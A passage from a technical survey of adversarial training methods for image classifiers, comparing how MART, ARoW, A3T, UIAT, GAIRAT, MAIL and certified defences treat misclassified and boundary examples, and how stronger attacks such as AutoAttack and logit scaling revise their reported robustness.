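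The soft weight makes MART misclassification-aware. Removing it stops the KL term from giving uncertain images more weight, but also makes the term stronger overall, because a weight of 1 replaces a smaller weight on every image. For images A, B and C, the average weight is 0.47, so removing it roughly doubles the regularisation. A fairer test would have lowered $\lambda$ to compensate.

In another ablation, Wang and colleagues applied the weighted KL term to 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, and robustness rose steadily. They chose the images at random, so the result shows only that the weighted term helps more when it covers more images, though they take it as support for treating misclassified and correctly classified examples differently.

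They also varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50 and found MART more robust than TRADES and less sensitive to $\lambda$. But TRADES has no boosted loss, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the soft weight either.

*A3T* provides a more useful comparison because it includes a WideResNet-34-10 trained with MART's public code, but with ordinary cross-entropy in place of the boosted loss. This version keeps the KL term and the soft weight. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.27% at the best checkpoint and 52.22% at the last, slightly below the 2020 figures for TRADES, which has no soft weight. At the last checkpoint, full MART was 8.1 points above standard training, and removing the boosted loss eliminated about 5.2 of those points. Protection against overfitting also seems to depend on the boosted loss, since the version without it lost about four points between its best and last checkpoints.

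These figures come from different research groups and apparently from single runs, so differences of a point mean little. Still, they suggest that misclassification awareness contributes little to robustness. Hua and colleagues' result with MART in *BulletTrain* is consistent with this, because robustness rose even though misclassified images received neither an attack nor KL regularisation.

### MART under AutoAttack

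Later work tested MART with AutoAttack or similarly strong attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim) and *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) both averaged three runs. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) combined two parts of AutoAttack with another attack that tries each wrong class in turn. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

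| Source | Network | Standard (%) | TRADES (%) | MART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.98 | 54.31 | 51.84 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 49.30 | 49.63 | 49.61 |
| Kanai and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 50.4 |
| Kanai and colleagues | ResNet-18 variant | 48.0 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80 | 51.91 | 51.93 |

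MART ranges from two points below standard training to one point above it, and never clearly beats TRADES. It does better on other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it beat standard training by 2.3 points in Yang and colleagues' tests and by 1.3 in Kanai and colleagues'. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.0 and 0.2 points, respectively.

*A3T* reports a much higher figure for a MART model from the public code page, 55.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 83.62%. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports the same clean accuracy for MART's released model, but only 53.67% under a 30-step CW attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack should be lower than that or only slightly higher, so 55.69% is very probably a mistake.

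MART also lost its lead over RST when both used unlabelled data. It was two points ahead under the 20-step attack in 2020, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists its WideResNet-28-10 at 56.29% and RST's at 59.53%. The listed MART model has a clean accuracy of 87.50%, not the published 86.30%, so it may not be the same model, but the difference in clean accuracy is too small to explain a fall of almost nine points in robust accuracy. Both models are now far behind the top of the leaderboard, where a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images reaches 73.71%.

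### Why the PGD figures were too high

Part of MART's original lead came from a weak baseline. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that small differences in settings, such as weight decay (the penalty on large parameters), can change robust accuracy by 5%. Yang and colleagues trained the standard method with a different weight decay and averaged the network's parameters over later epochs. Their WideResNet-34-10 reached 57.50% under PGD-20, compared with 52.68% in the 2020 tests. MART reached 57.84%, so its lead fell from almost six points to 0.3 even without a stronger attack.

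The choice of attack explains the rest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MART's accuracy was 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, compared with 3.5 points for standard training and 2.5 for TRADES. In separate work on probabilistic margins, Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar drop for MART over five runs, from 55.61% to 51.40%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* attributes such drops to "moderate forms of gradient masking" and reports an extreme case, in which the accuracy of a very large MART model trained with unlabelled data fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks.

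Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of AutoAttack separately. MART kept 56.30% accuracy under the version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, but only 51.87% under the version that uses the difference of logits ratio. Croce and Hein define this loss, for a chosen wrong class $t$, as

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})},$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits and $\pi_1$, $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Dividing by a difference of logits makes the loss independent of their scale. AutoAttack runs this attack against nine wrong classes in turn.

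MART's gradients therefore still lead to successful attacks if the attack uses the right loss and target. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left MART with 58.59% accuracy, so it was weaker than either version of PGD. This helps explain why the 2020 checks found nothing wrong, since a gradient-free attack that does no better than PGD doesn't show that PGD is close to the worst case.

Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the logit margin, the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. Suppose that a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the image can change the logit of class $k$ by at most $L_k\varepsilon$. The network is then certain to withstand every permitted perturbation if, for every wrong class $k$,

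$$z_y(x)-z_k(x) > (L_y+L_k)\,\varepsilon .$$

To be robust, a network needs either large margins or logits that change slowly. After standard adversarial training, one group of training images had large margins and another had margins near zero. With MART and several methods that weight examples by importance, most margins were near zero. Kanai and colleagues conclude that these methods shrink the margins of easy images without widening those of difficult ones. This conflicts with the purpose of MART's boosted loss, which Wang and colleagues designed to widen the margin.

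Small margins explain why MART's models are fragile, but they don't fully explain why PGD misses the weakness. PGD may miss it because several wrong classes are almost equally close. Maximising cross-entropy raises the scores of all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the CW attack raises whichever wrong class scores highest at each step. Either attack can fail where one aimed at a single wrong class would succeed. Croce and Hein found evidence of this in a model trained with MMA, which gives each image its own perturbation budget. The model's accuracy was 50.26% under the untargeted version of their attack but 41.74% under the targeted version, whereas the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 46.03% to 44.28%. They did not test MART, but it showed a similar pattern in the probabilistic-margin tests, with 54.72% accuracy under CW and 51.40% under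 AutoAttack.

### ARoW: regularising the examples an attack damages

Yang and colleagues argue that MART should base its weight on the network's prediction for the attacked image, not the clean one. MART's weight is one minus the probability that the network gives the true class on the clean image. If that probability is 0.90 on the clean image and 0.10 on the attacked one, the weight is only 0.10, although the attack succeeds. Their method, Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization (ARoW), uses the probability on the attacked image instead, which makes the weight 0.90.

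They derive it from the same split of robust error into natural and boundary error that underlies TRADES. If an attack changes a correct prediction to a wrong one, some wrong class is at least as probable as the true class, so the true class cannot have a probability above ½. Leaving ties aside, this gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\big(h(x)\neq y\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(h(x')\neq h(x)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(p_y(x')<\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

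where $x'$ is a permitted perturbation that changes the prediction, if one exists. With two classes, the two sides are equal. Yang and colleagues replace the last indicator with $2(1-p_y(x'))$, which is greater than 1 whenever $p_y(x')$ is below ½. The other replacements follow TRADES closely, and the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ARoW}} = \mathrm{LS}\big(p(x),y\big) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\big(1-p_y(x')\big).$$

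LS is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others. Smoothing tends to make the predicted probabilities more accurate, which matters because the weight depends on them. Yang and colleagues point out that MART has no comparable theoretical bound, but concede that their own bound does not carry over to the final loss, because KL divergence is not an upper bound on the error it replaces.

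ARoW also differs from MART in computing its main loss on clean images rather than attacked ones. On WideResNet-34-10, ARoW had higher accuracy than MART on clean images (87.65% vs. 83.17%), under PGD-20 (58.38% vs. 57.84%) and under AutoAttack (55.15% vs. 51.84%).

The comparison with TRADES shows the weight's own contribution more clearly, because the two losses are otherwise almost the same. AutoAttack accuracy was 54.66% for TRADES and 55.15% for ARoW when both used label smoothing, and 54.31% and 55.01% when neither did. Weighting by vulnerability therefore added about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The gain was only 0.34 points with 500,000 unlabelled images, where ARoW reached 60.91% and a TRADES-based method with the same activation function and parameter averaging reached 60.57%.

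To see which test images benefit, Yang and colleagues sorted them by the probability that a standard adversarially trained network gave the true class under attack, then counted how many each method classified correctly under AutoAttack. Where that probability was between 0.3 and 0.5, ARoW classified 865 images correctly and MART 729. Where it was below 0.3, ARoW classified 148 correctly and MART 150. ARoW's gain over MART therefore came mainly from moderately vulnerable images, and not from the most vulnerable. The MART model in this test classified 5,356 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, or 53.6%. This is well above MART's average of 51.84% in the main results, and it makes ARoW's lead roughly half as large as it was there.

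They also tried Confidence Weighted regularization (CoW), which nearly reverses MART's weighting. CoW replaces ARoW's weight with $p_y(x)$, so the images the network classifies most confidently get the highest weight. The table shows the weighted KL term for images A, B and C at the strengths used for WideResNet-34-10.

| Method | Weight on the KL term | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
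| TRADES | 1 | 0.73 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| MART | $1-p_y(x)$ | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| ARoW | $1-p_y(x')$ | 0.22 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| CoW | $p_y(x)$ | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The bound for CoW does not hold with more than two classes, because it assumes that a correct prediction always has a probability above ½. A correctly classified image with clean probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 is a counterexample. If an attack changes its predicted class, the image adds 1 to the boundary error but only 0.80 to the supposed upper bound.

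CoW nevertheless worked well. Under the logit-ratio attack it kept 54.79% accuracy, against 51.87% for MART. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that MART's weighting is suboptimal, but CoW also has a different main loss, so the weighting may not be the reason. ARoW, which has the same main loss as CoW, reached 55.17% under the same attack. Moving most of the regularisation from misclassified image C to guarded image A, as CoW does in the table, therefore lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

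## Should misclassified examples be attacked during training at all?

MART and ARoW change how much a misclassified image counts, but they attack it like any other image. The attack raises the loss on the true label, so it makes the mistake worse when the network is already wrong. In the earlier table, the attack cuts the true-class probability of image C from 0.20 to 0.05. The network must then learn the true label from an input harder than the one it already misclassified.

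Suppose a one-dimensional classifier labels numbers above 0 as positive, and a training example at −0.3 is really positive. With a budget of 0.5, the usual attack moves the example to −0.8, so training pulls the decision boundary towards −0.8. Training on the clean example would pull it only towards −0.3, with less risk of labelling negative examples as positive. The argument for the usual attack is that the classifier is robust at this example only if it labels everything from −0.8 to 0.2 as positive, so a boundary at −0.3 isn't enough. The disagreement is about whether to train for that robustness before the classifier gets the clean example right.

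### Attacking the predicted label

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, in *A3T*, argue that the usual attack is one cause of overfitting. Attacked versions of misclassified examples are harder to classify than the originals, so fitting them forces complicated adjustments to the decision boundary, which do not carry over to new inputs. Their method, accuracy-aware adversarial training (A3T), attacks the label that the network predicts instead of the true one:

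$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(p(x'),\,h(x)\big).$$

Training then uses $x'$ with the true label $y$. If the network classifies $x$ correctly, $h(x)=y$ and this is the ordinary attack. If it misclassifies $x$, the perturbation moves the input away from the wrongly predicted class. The example at −0.3 moves to 0.2, where the classifier is already correct.

With two classes, lowering the probability of the wrong class always raises that of the true class, so the perturbation makes a misclassified example easier. With more classes, the perturbation may lead to a different mistake. For image C, the model assigns probabilities of 0.20 each to the true class and the remaining class, so the perturbation could change the prediction to either one.

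*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) gives some idea of how often attacking a wrong prediction restores the true class. An attack on a TRADES model fooled it on 2,908 CIFAR-10 test images that it had classified correctly when clean. A second attack, aimed at the wrong predictions, changed 2,889 of them: 1,928 images (66% of the 2,908) returned to the true class, and 961 moved to another wrong class. The rate is probably lower for images that the network misclassifies without any attack, since they did not start on the right side of the decision boundary.

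Altinisik and colleagues report that A3T generalises better than existing methods, with comparable robustness, on image classification, the language tasks of the GLUE benchmark and tabular data. This range is a strength, because most work on unequal treatment of examples uses only images. But A3T still shows robust overfitting, so the usual attack on misclassified examples can't be the only cause of that overfitting. The comparison with MART under AutoAttack also relies on the doubtful figure of 55.69%. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, measured 51.10% for MART on WideResNet-34-10.

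### Inverse adversarial examples

Dong and colleagues object to a different part of training. They keep the usual attack on misclassified images but change the prediction that a KL term tells the network to match. To find a better target, they run PGD with the sign of each step reversed, so that it lowers the loss. The result, an inverse adversarial example $\check{x}$, is a nearby image on which the network does better than on the original. They allow it a budget of 4/255, half that of the attack. The basic loss is

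$$\ell = L\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\check{x})\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

with $\lambda=3.5$ on CIFAR-10. MART's KL term, by comparison, uses the clean prediction $p(x)$ as the target.

It is possible to work out how much the target matters. For a fixed target $t$, this loss is lowest when the attacked prediction is

$$p_k(x') = \frac{\mathbb{1}(k=y)+\lambda t_k}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the target is the clean prediction for image C (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), the prediction on the attacked image that minimizes the loss is about (0.38, 0.47, 0.16), so the network would still misclassify the image even if it fit the loss perfectly. If an inverse perturbation improves the target to (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), for example, the loss-minimizing prediction becomes (0.61, 0.27, 0.12), which is correct.

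This is a problem for KL-based regularisers, especially MART, which gives the KL term more weight when the clean prediction is poor. But the harm may be temporary. TRADES and MART also push the clean prediction towards the true label, so the target improves during training. Even at first, the poor target is better than the attacked prediction, since it gives image C's true class a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.05. This may be why a KL term could help misclassified images in the 13% experiment.

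The direct evidence of harm is weak. Dong and colleagues ranked test images by loss and found that accuracy fell more under attack in the high-loss half. At 8/255, the gap between the two halves was 73.6 points for TRADES and 69.4 for their method. But their TRADES model misclassified only 17.55% of clean test images, so about two-thirds of the high-loss half must have been correctly classified. The comparison shows that low-confidence images are fragile, but not that matching a wrong clean prediction during training causes the fragility.

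Their full method, Universal Inverse Adversarial Training (UIAT), needs less computation because all images of a class share one inverse perturbation, which takes a single gradient step per batch. It also adds a term that keeps the network's internal representation of the inverse example close to that of the clean image, and averages the target predictions over epochs. The table compares versions of the method with earlier methods, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

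| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.80 | 51.40 | 47.68 |
| TRADES | 82.45 | 52.21 | 48.88 |
| MART | 82.20 | 53.94 | 48.04 |
| Inverse perturbation for each image | 83.97 | 53.98 | 48.33 |
| Shared inverse perturbation only | 85.19 | 53.56 | 47.63 |
| Full UIAT | 85.01 | 54.63 | 49.11 |

Replacing the clean target with an inverse example for each image gives less robustness under AutoAttack than TRADES, which keeps the clean target. UIAT's small lead over TRADES depends on the representation term and the averaging, neither of which is specific to misclassified images. Its 2.6-point gain in clean accuracy over TRADES is more convincing. On CIFAR-100, UIAT also led under AutoAttack, with 25.73% against 24.58% for MART and 23.14% for TRADES, but on SVHN it was slightly behind TRADES. TRADES was also more robust to perturbations larger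 than 8/255.

The result of a variant that needs less computation is hard to reconcile with the claim of serious harm. This variant aligns attacked images with the clean predictions until a chosen epoch, then computes the inverse targets once and keeps them fixed. It therefore uses the supposedly harmful targets early in training, when misclassified images are most common, yet it reached 49.05% accuracy under AutoAttack.

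Li and colleagues independently studied the same kind of loss-lowering perturbation, but applied it to all images. They call the result a collaborative example. They first trained a network on clean images with a KL term that matched its prediction on each collaborative example to its prediction on the clean image. Robust accuracy rose well above the near-zero level of ordinary training, although no attacked images were used in training, but stayed below that of TRADES. Their main method, squeeze training, finds a loss-raising and a loss-lowering version of each image and penalises the difference between the two predictions. Over seven runs with ResNet-18, it averaged 50.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 49.37% for TRADES and 47.49% for MART. Loss-lowering perturbations can therefore help even when misclassified images are not treated differently from the rest.

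They also found that TRADES already uses some of these perturbations, though their share stayed below half and fell during training. The TRADES attack moves away from the clean prediction without using the true label, so it sometimes lowers the loss. For a misclassified image, it is therefore closer to A3T's attack than to the standard one, and the objection to pushing wrong answers further from the label applies less to it.

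### Single-step training

Single-step training replaces PGD with FGSM, which makes it much cheaper but prone to a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-step attack, while its robust accuracy under PGD falls almost to zero and its clean accuracy hardly changes. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, studied this failure by dividing training examples into five groups. Two are the familiar boundary and guarded groups. The other three split the misclassified examples by what happens under attack:

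- the network repeats the same wrong answer;
- it switches to the true label;
- it switches to another wrong label.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly initialised FGSM and a budget of 8/255 lost its robustness at epoch 91. The attack suddenly stopped fooling the network on most correctly classified images, and it changed the network's predictions on most misclassified images to the true labels. This second effect was a symptom of failure here. A3T tries to produce it on purpose, but still attacks correctly classified images effectively.

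Gui and colleagues then tested whether misclassified images need an attack. In separate runs, they attacked only the images the network currently classified correctly, only those it misclassified, or all of them, and trained on clean versions of the rest. Attacking only the correctly classified images made training stable but gave lower robust accuracy than attacking all images. Attacking only the misclassified images made training unstable and gave much lower robust accuracy. They take the last result as evidence that attacked misclassified images do damage, but that run also left every correctly classified image clean, which alone could explain the loss of robustness.

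The first result supports the claim that misclassified examples need some perturbation. It also suggests that the drop in the 13% experiment didn't come only from using a fixed list of images, because here the groups changed with the network's current predictions. But the result may not extend to PGD training, where Hua and colleagues left misclassified images clean with little or no loss in performance.

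Sorting by loss gave less clear results. Without any removal, final robust accuracy under a ten-step attack was 1.23%. When Gui and colleagues discarded attacked images with a loss above 5, about 200 of 50,000, accuracy was 1.43%. Lowering the limit to 4.5, where the network gives the true class a probability of about 1%, removed about 500 images and raised accuracy to 43.71%. However, discarding images with a loss *below* 1 also prevented the collapse, and discarding those below 1.5, about half the set, gave the best final accuracy, 50.83%. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on badly misclassified images alone.

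Their training method, ETA, keeps all the images but adds a stability penalty that, much like MART's, grows as the true-class probability falls. ETA reached 56.63% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 54.38% for FGSM-MEP, a single-step method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. Under the CW attack, FGSM-MEP did better, with 50.72% to ETA's 49.86%.

### Training for a guarantee

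Certified defences provide a proof that no permitted perturbation can change the prediction, rather than a test against known attacks. In *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether misclassified examples also matter for these defences. They started from COLT, a method that works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a region containing every output the permitted perturbations could produce, then trains on the worst point it can find in that region. The guarantee comes from a separate verification step after training.

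They first kept the perturbations but used the network's own wrong predictions as the targets for misclassified images. The "verified error", the share of correctly classified training images that an attack flips, fell drastically, but so did clean accuracy. The verified error can fall because the network gets fewer images right. If 80 of 100 images are correct and an attack flips 20, the verified error is 25%. If only 50 are correct and the attack flips 5, it falls to 10%, although the number of images that stay correct under attack has dropped from 60 to 45.

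The final method, MAAR, keeps the true labels and adds a KL term with MART's soft weight. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, it certified 62.8% of test images, compared with 58.6% or 59.6% for COLT, depending on the comparison. Its clean accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 80.0% for COLT. Giving all examples the same weight reduced the certified share to 60.8%, so the weighting appears to add two points. But as with MART, changing the weights also changes the overall strength of the regularisation. On MNIST, MAAR beat COLT by only 0.2 points.

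Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, recommend nearly the opposite. They use randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the most common prediction. If the network is right on a share $p_f$ of the noisy copies, the guarantee covers every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_f),$$

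where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, a share of 0.9 guarantees a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.6 only 0.13.

CAT-RS draws four noisy copies of each training image. It then samples a number $K$ from a binomial distribution whose success rate is the share of copies the network classifies correctly, and trains on the $K$ easiest copies, or on one if $K$ is zero. It adds a search for worst-case noise only when $K=4$. This search always runs if the network classifies all four copies correctly, but has only a 0.4% chance of running if it classifies one correctly. The network therefore still trains on misclassified images with random noise, but the adversarial search almost never runs on them.

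With $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, CAT-RS certified 38.5% of test images at a radius of 1, compared with 33.7% for SmoothAdv, which applies an adversarial search to every image. CAT-RS had lower accuracy at radius zero (62.3% against 65.3%) but a higher average certified radius (0.757 against 0.684). However, this average can be high even when a model does worse on difficult images. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a method that discards hard examples reached almost the same average, 0.759, with only 59.0% accuracy at radius zero.

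### Whether to perturb, and how

Evidence that misclassified examples need not be perturbed comes mainly from *BulletTrain* and MMA, which leave them clean. Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, comes close to this because it stops the attack at or soon after the first error. CAT-RS still adds noise to misclassified examples, so its results are evidence only against the need for a worst-case search.

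A3T still perturbs misclassified images, but in a different direction. UIAT, squeeze training and MAAR all still search for loss-raising perturbations of these images, so their gains come from how training uses those perturbations. These gains are consistent with the drastic drop in the 13% experiment, as is Gui and colleagues' finding that leaving misclassified images clean reduces robustness in single-step training.

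## Do examples near the decision boundary deserve more weight?

Other methods attack every example as usual but change how much each one counts in the loss. The best known, GAIRAT, gives the most weight to examples that become misclassified within a few attack steps. This raised robust accuracy under PGD by about six points, but GAIRAT is less robust than standard adversarial training under stronger attacks. Later methods with milder weights avoided this drop in robustness and sometimes gained a point or two. The idea was always controversial. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) points out that MMA does nearly the opposite, perturbing examples near the boundary less.

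### The capacity argument

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues start from the difficulty of fitting attacked images. Under ordinary training, a ResNet-18 can fit every clean training image in CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, it still misclassified some attacked training images after 100 epochs, and much larger networks reduced this error only modestly. With a budget of 16/255, adversarial training hardly reached zero error even on the clean training images.

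Their explanation is that adversarial training requires the network to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image, not just at one point. This takes much more of the network's capacity, meaning its ability to represent complicated functions. If capacity is scarce, training should use it on the examples that shape the decision boundary.

They compare this with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side of it. Removing any other example leaves the classifier unchanged.

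Cross-entropy already gives somewhat more weight to difficult examples. For the attacked versions of images A, B and C in the earlier table, its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95 in size, so the gradient for the misclassified image C is about three times as large as for the guarded image A. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in adversarial training, because the network learns to prevent the attack from producing large losses, which makes the size of the loss a poorer guide to which examples matter. They therefore add explicit weights.

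The evidence that capacity is scarce is mixed. Attacked images are harder to fit, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments a network eventually fitted even the hardest ones. Robust overfitting also suggests that fitting the training set isn't the only difficulty. GAIRAT attributes robust overfitting to guarded images, which become more numerous during training and outweigh the few that the attack can still flip.

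### How GAIRAT sets the weights

GAIRAT bases each weight on $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps an image withstands. If the attack takes $K$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ shifts the point where the weight falls. As $\lambda$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes standard adversarial training. With $\lambda=0$ and ten steps, the formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{2\kappa-10})$. The weight then falls sharply, from 0.88 for an image that withstands four steps to 0.50 for five and 0.12 for six.

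Images A, B and C, with $\kappa$ equal to 10, 3 and 0, get weights of about 0.00005, 0.98 and 1.00. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch so that their average is 1, multiplies each image's attacked cross-entropy by its weight and updates the network as usual. When we include the gradient sizes above, image C now contributes about 70,000 times as much to the update as image A.

Misclassified images therefore get slightly more weight than boundary images, so a gain or loss with GAIRAT can't be attributed to boundary examples alone. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues mention the option of discarding misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but they don't do so.

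Early in training, the step count gives little information about an image, because the boundary is still far from its final position. GAIRAT therefore starts with a burn-in period in which all weights are 1. In the ResNet-18 experiments, this lasted 30 of the 100 epochs. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that after the burn-in, about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2.

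The comparison with support vectors fails when an example moves closer to the decision boundary. A support vector machine can ignore an example only while it stays outside the margin, and the example counts again once it falls inside. GAIRAT restores an image's weight only when PGD needs fewer steps to change its predicted class. An image that is now much closer to the boundary, but is still classified correctly after all ten steps, keeps a weight of almost zero.

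Under PGD, the method looked more robust than standard adversarial training. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) reports the median of five runs with WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under PGD-20, against 51.96% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower (85.75% against 86.92%). At the last checkpoint, GAIRAT reached 53.76% under PGD-20 and standard adversarial training reached 46.73%. Under PGD+, a longer attack that runs 40 steps from each of five random starts, GAIRAT still led by 4.3 points at the best checkpoint.

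Combining the weights with friendly adversarial training gave 88.59% clean accuracy and 56.21% accuracy under PGD-20. Both are higher than with standard training, so the weights seemed to improve robustness without the usual drop in clean accuracy.

### The logit-scaling attack

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) slightly modifies PGD by multiplying the network's logits by a positive constant $\alpha$ before converting them to probabilities when computing the perturbation. This changes the gradient that the attack follows but not the class that the network predicts, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

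They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100. The table compares the published last-checkpoint figures with their results for $\alpha=10$.

| Method | PGD-20, published (%) | PGD-20, logits × 10 (%) | PGD+, published (%) | PGD+, logits × 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

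The scaled attack was much stronger than ordinary PGD against GAIRAT but weaker against the other two methods. Robustness depends on the strongest attack available for each model, so the PGD-20 comparison should use 43.89% for GAIRAT under the scaled attack and 46.73% for standard training under the ordinary one. GAIRAT then trails standard training by almost three points, instead of leading by seven as it does when both face ordinary PGD.

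Hitaj and colleagues trained their own GAIRAT network but took the unscaled figures from earlier work, so the columns don't come from exactly the same models. This difference can't explain a drop of ten points, and they describe a similar fall, from 55% to 44%, in their summary. Running ordinary PGD for more steps would not have revealed the weakness, because 200 steps did little more damage than 20.

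The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image shows why scaling can matter:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each wrong class $k$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability, in the direction that raises its logit relative to that of the true class $y$. If the true logit is 20 above every other, each wrong class has a probability below about 0.000000002, and the gradient can round to zero, as in the gradient masking described earlier. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the gap to 2. With two classes, the wrong one then has a probability of 0.12, and the gradient is usable again.

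That remedy makes the logits smaller, whereas the attack on GAIRAT makes them larger. Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling the logits up strengthens the gradient and so restores its flow to the image. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a larger gradient makes no difference unless the original entries had rounded to zero. More likely, scaling corrects the gradient's direction.

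For example, suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0.5 each. The rival is the easiest class to reach, but it has only 14% of the probability assigned to the wrong classes. Most of the gradient comes from the other eight, whose gradients may point in other directions. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 72%, so the attack concentrates on the rival.

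Kanai and colleagues found that GAIRAT, like some other methods, leaves most logit margins near zero, where this kind of dispersion is likely. Standard training leaves more large margins, and multiplying those by 10 makes the gradient vanish, which would explain why the scaled attack was weaker against standard training. The CW attack provides further evidence because it always pushes towards the strongest wrong class and needs no scaling. When Wang and colleagues, who developed the probabilistic margin, tested ResNet-18 models, CW reduced accuracy to 39.86% for GAIRAT and 51.61% for standard training.

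Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD but "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They argued that no one should expect training with one attack to protect against all others. However, standard adversarial training also uses only PGD, and it resists other attacks better. Gao and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training GAIRAT with the CW attack. Its accuracy under CW still fell, so the choice of training attack doesn't fully explain the weakness.

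A GAIRAT model trained with additional pseudo-labelled images did much better, with 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is close to RST's accuracy, and RST has no boundary weights, so the extra data may account for most of the result.

### Replacing step counts with margins

Wang and colleagues blame GAIRAT's weakness on the step count $\kappa$, which depends on the path of the attack and is too coarse at its maximum. With a ten-step attack, $\kappa=10$ includes both completely safe images and images that one more step would flip, and GAIRAT gives almost no weight to either. They also found that images with $\kappa=7$ and $\kappa=9$ had nearly the same typical probability margins.

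Their method, Margin-Aware Instance reweighting Learning (MAIL), uses the probability margin instead, usually that of the attacked image:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}} .$$

The weight is ½ at a margin of $\beta$, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it falls as the margin grows. Like GAIRAT, MAIL rescales the weights in each batch. It starts applying them at epoch 75 of 100.

MAIL comes in several versions. MAIL-AT weights the attacked cross-entropy, with $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$. MAIL-TRADES keeps the clean cross-entropy at full strength for every image and weights only the KL term, with $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$. The weights for images A, B and C before rescaling are as follows.

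| Method | Image A (guarded) | Image B (boundary) | Image C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
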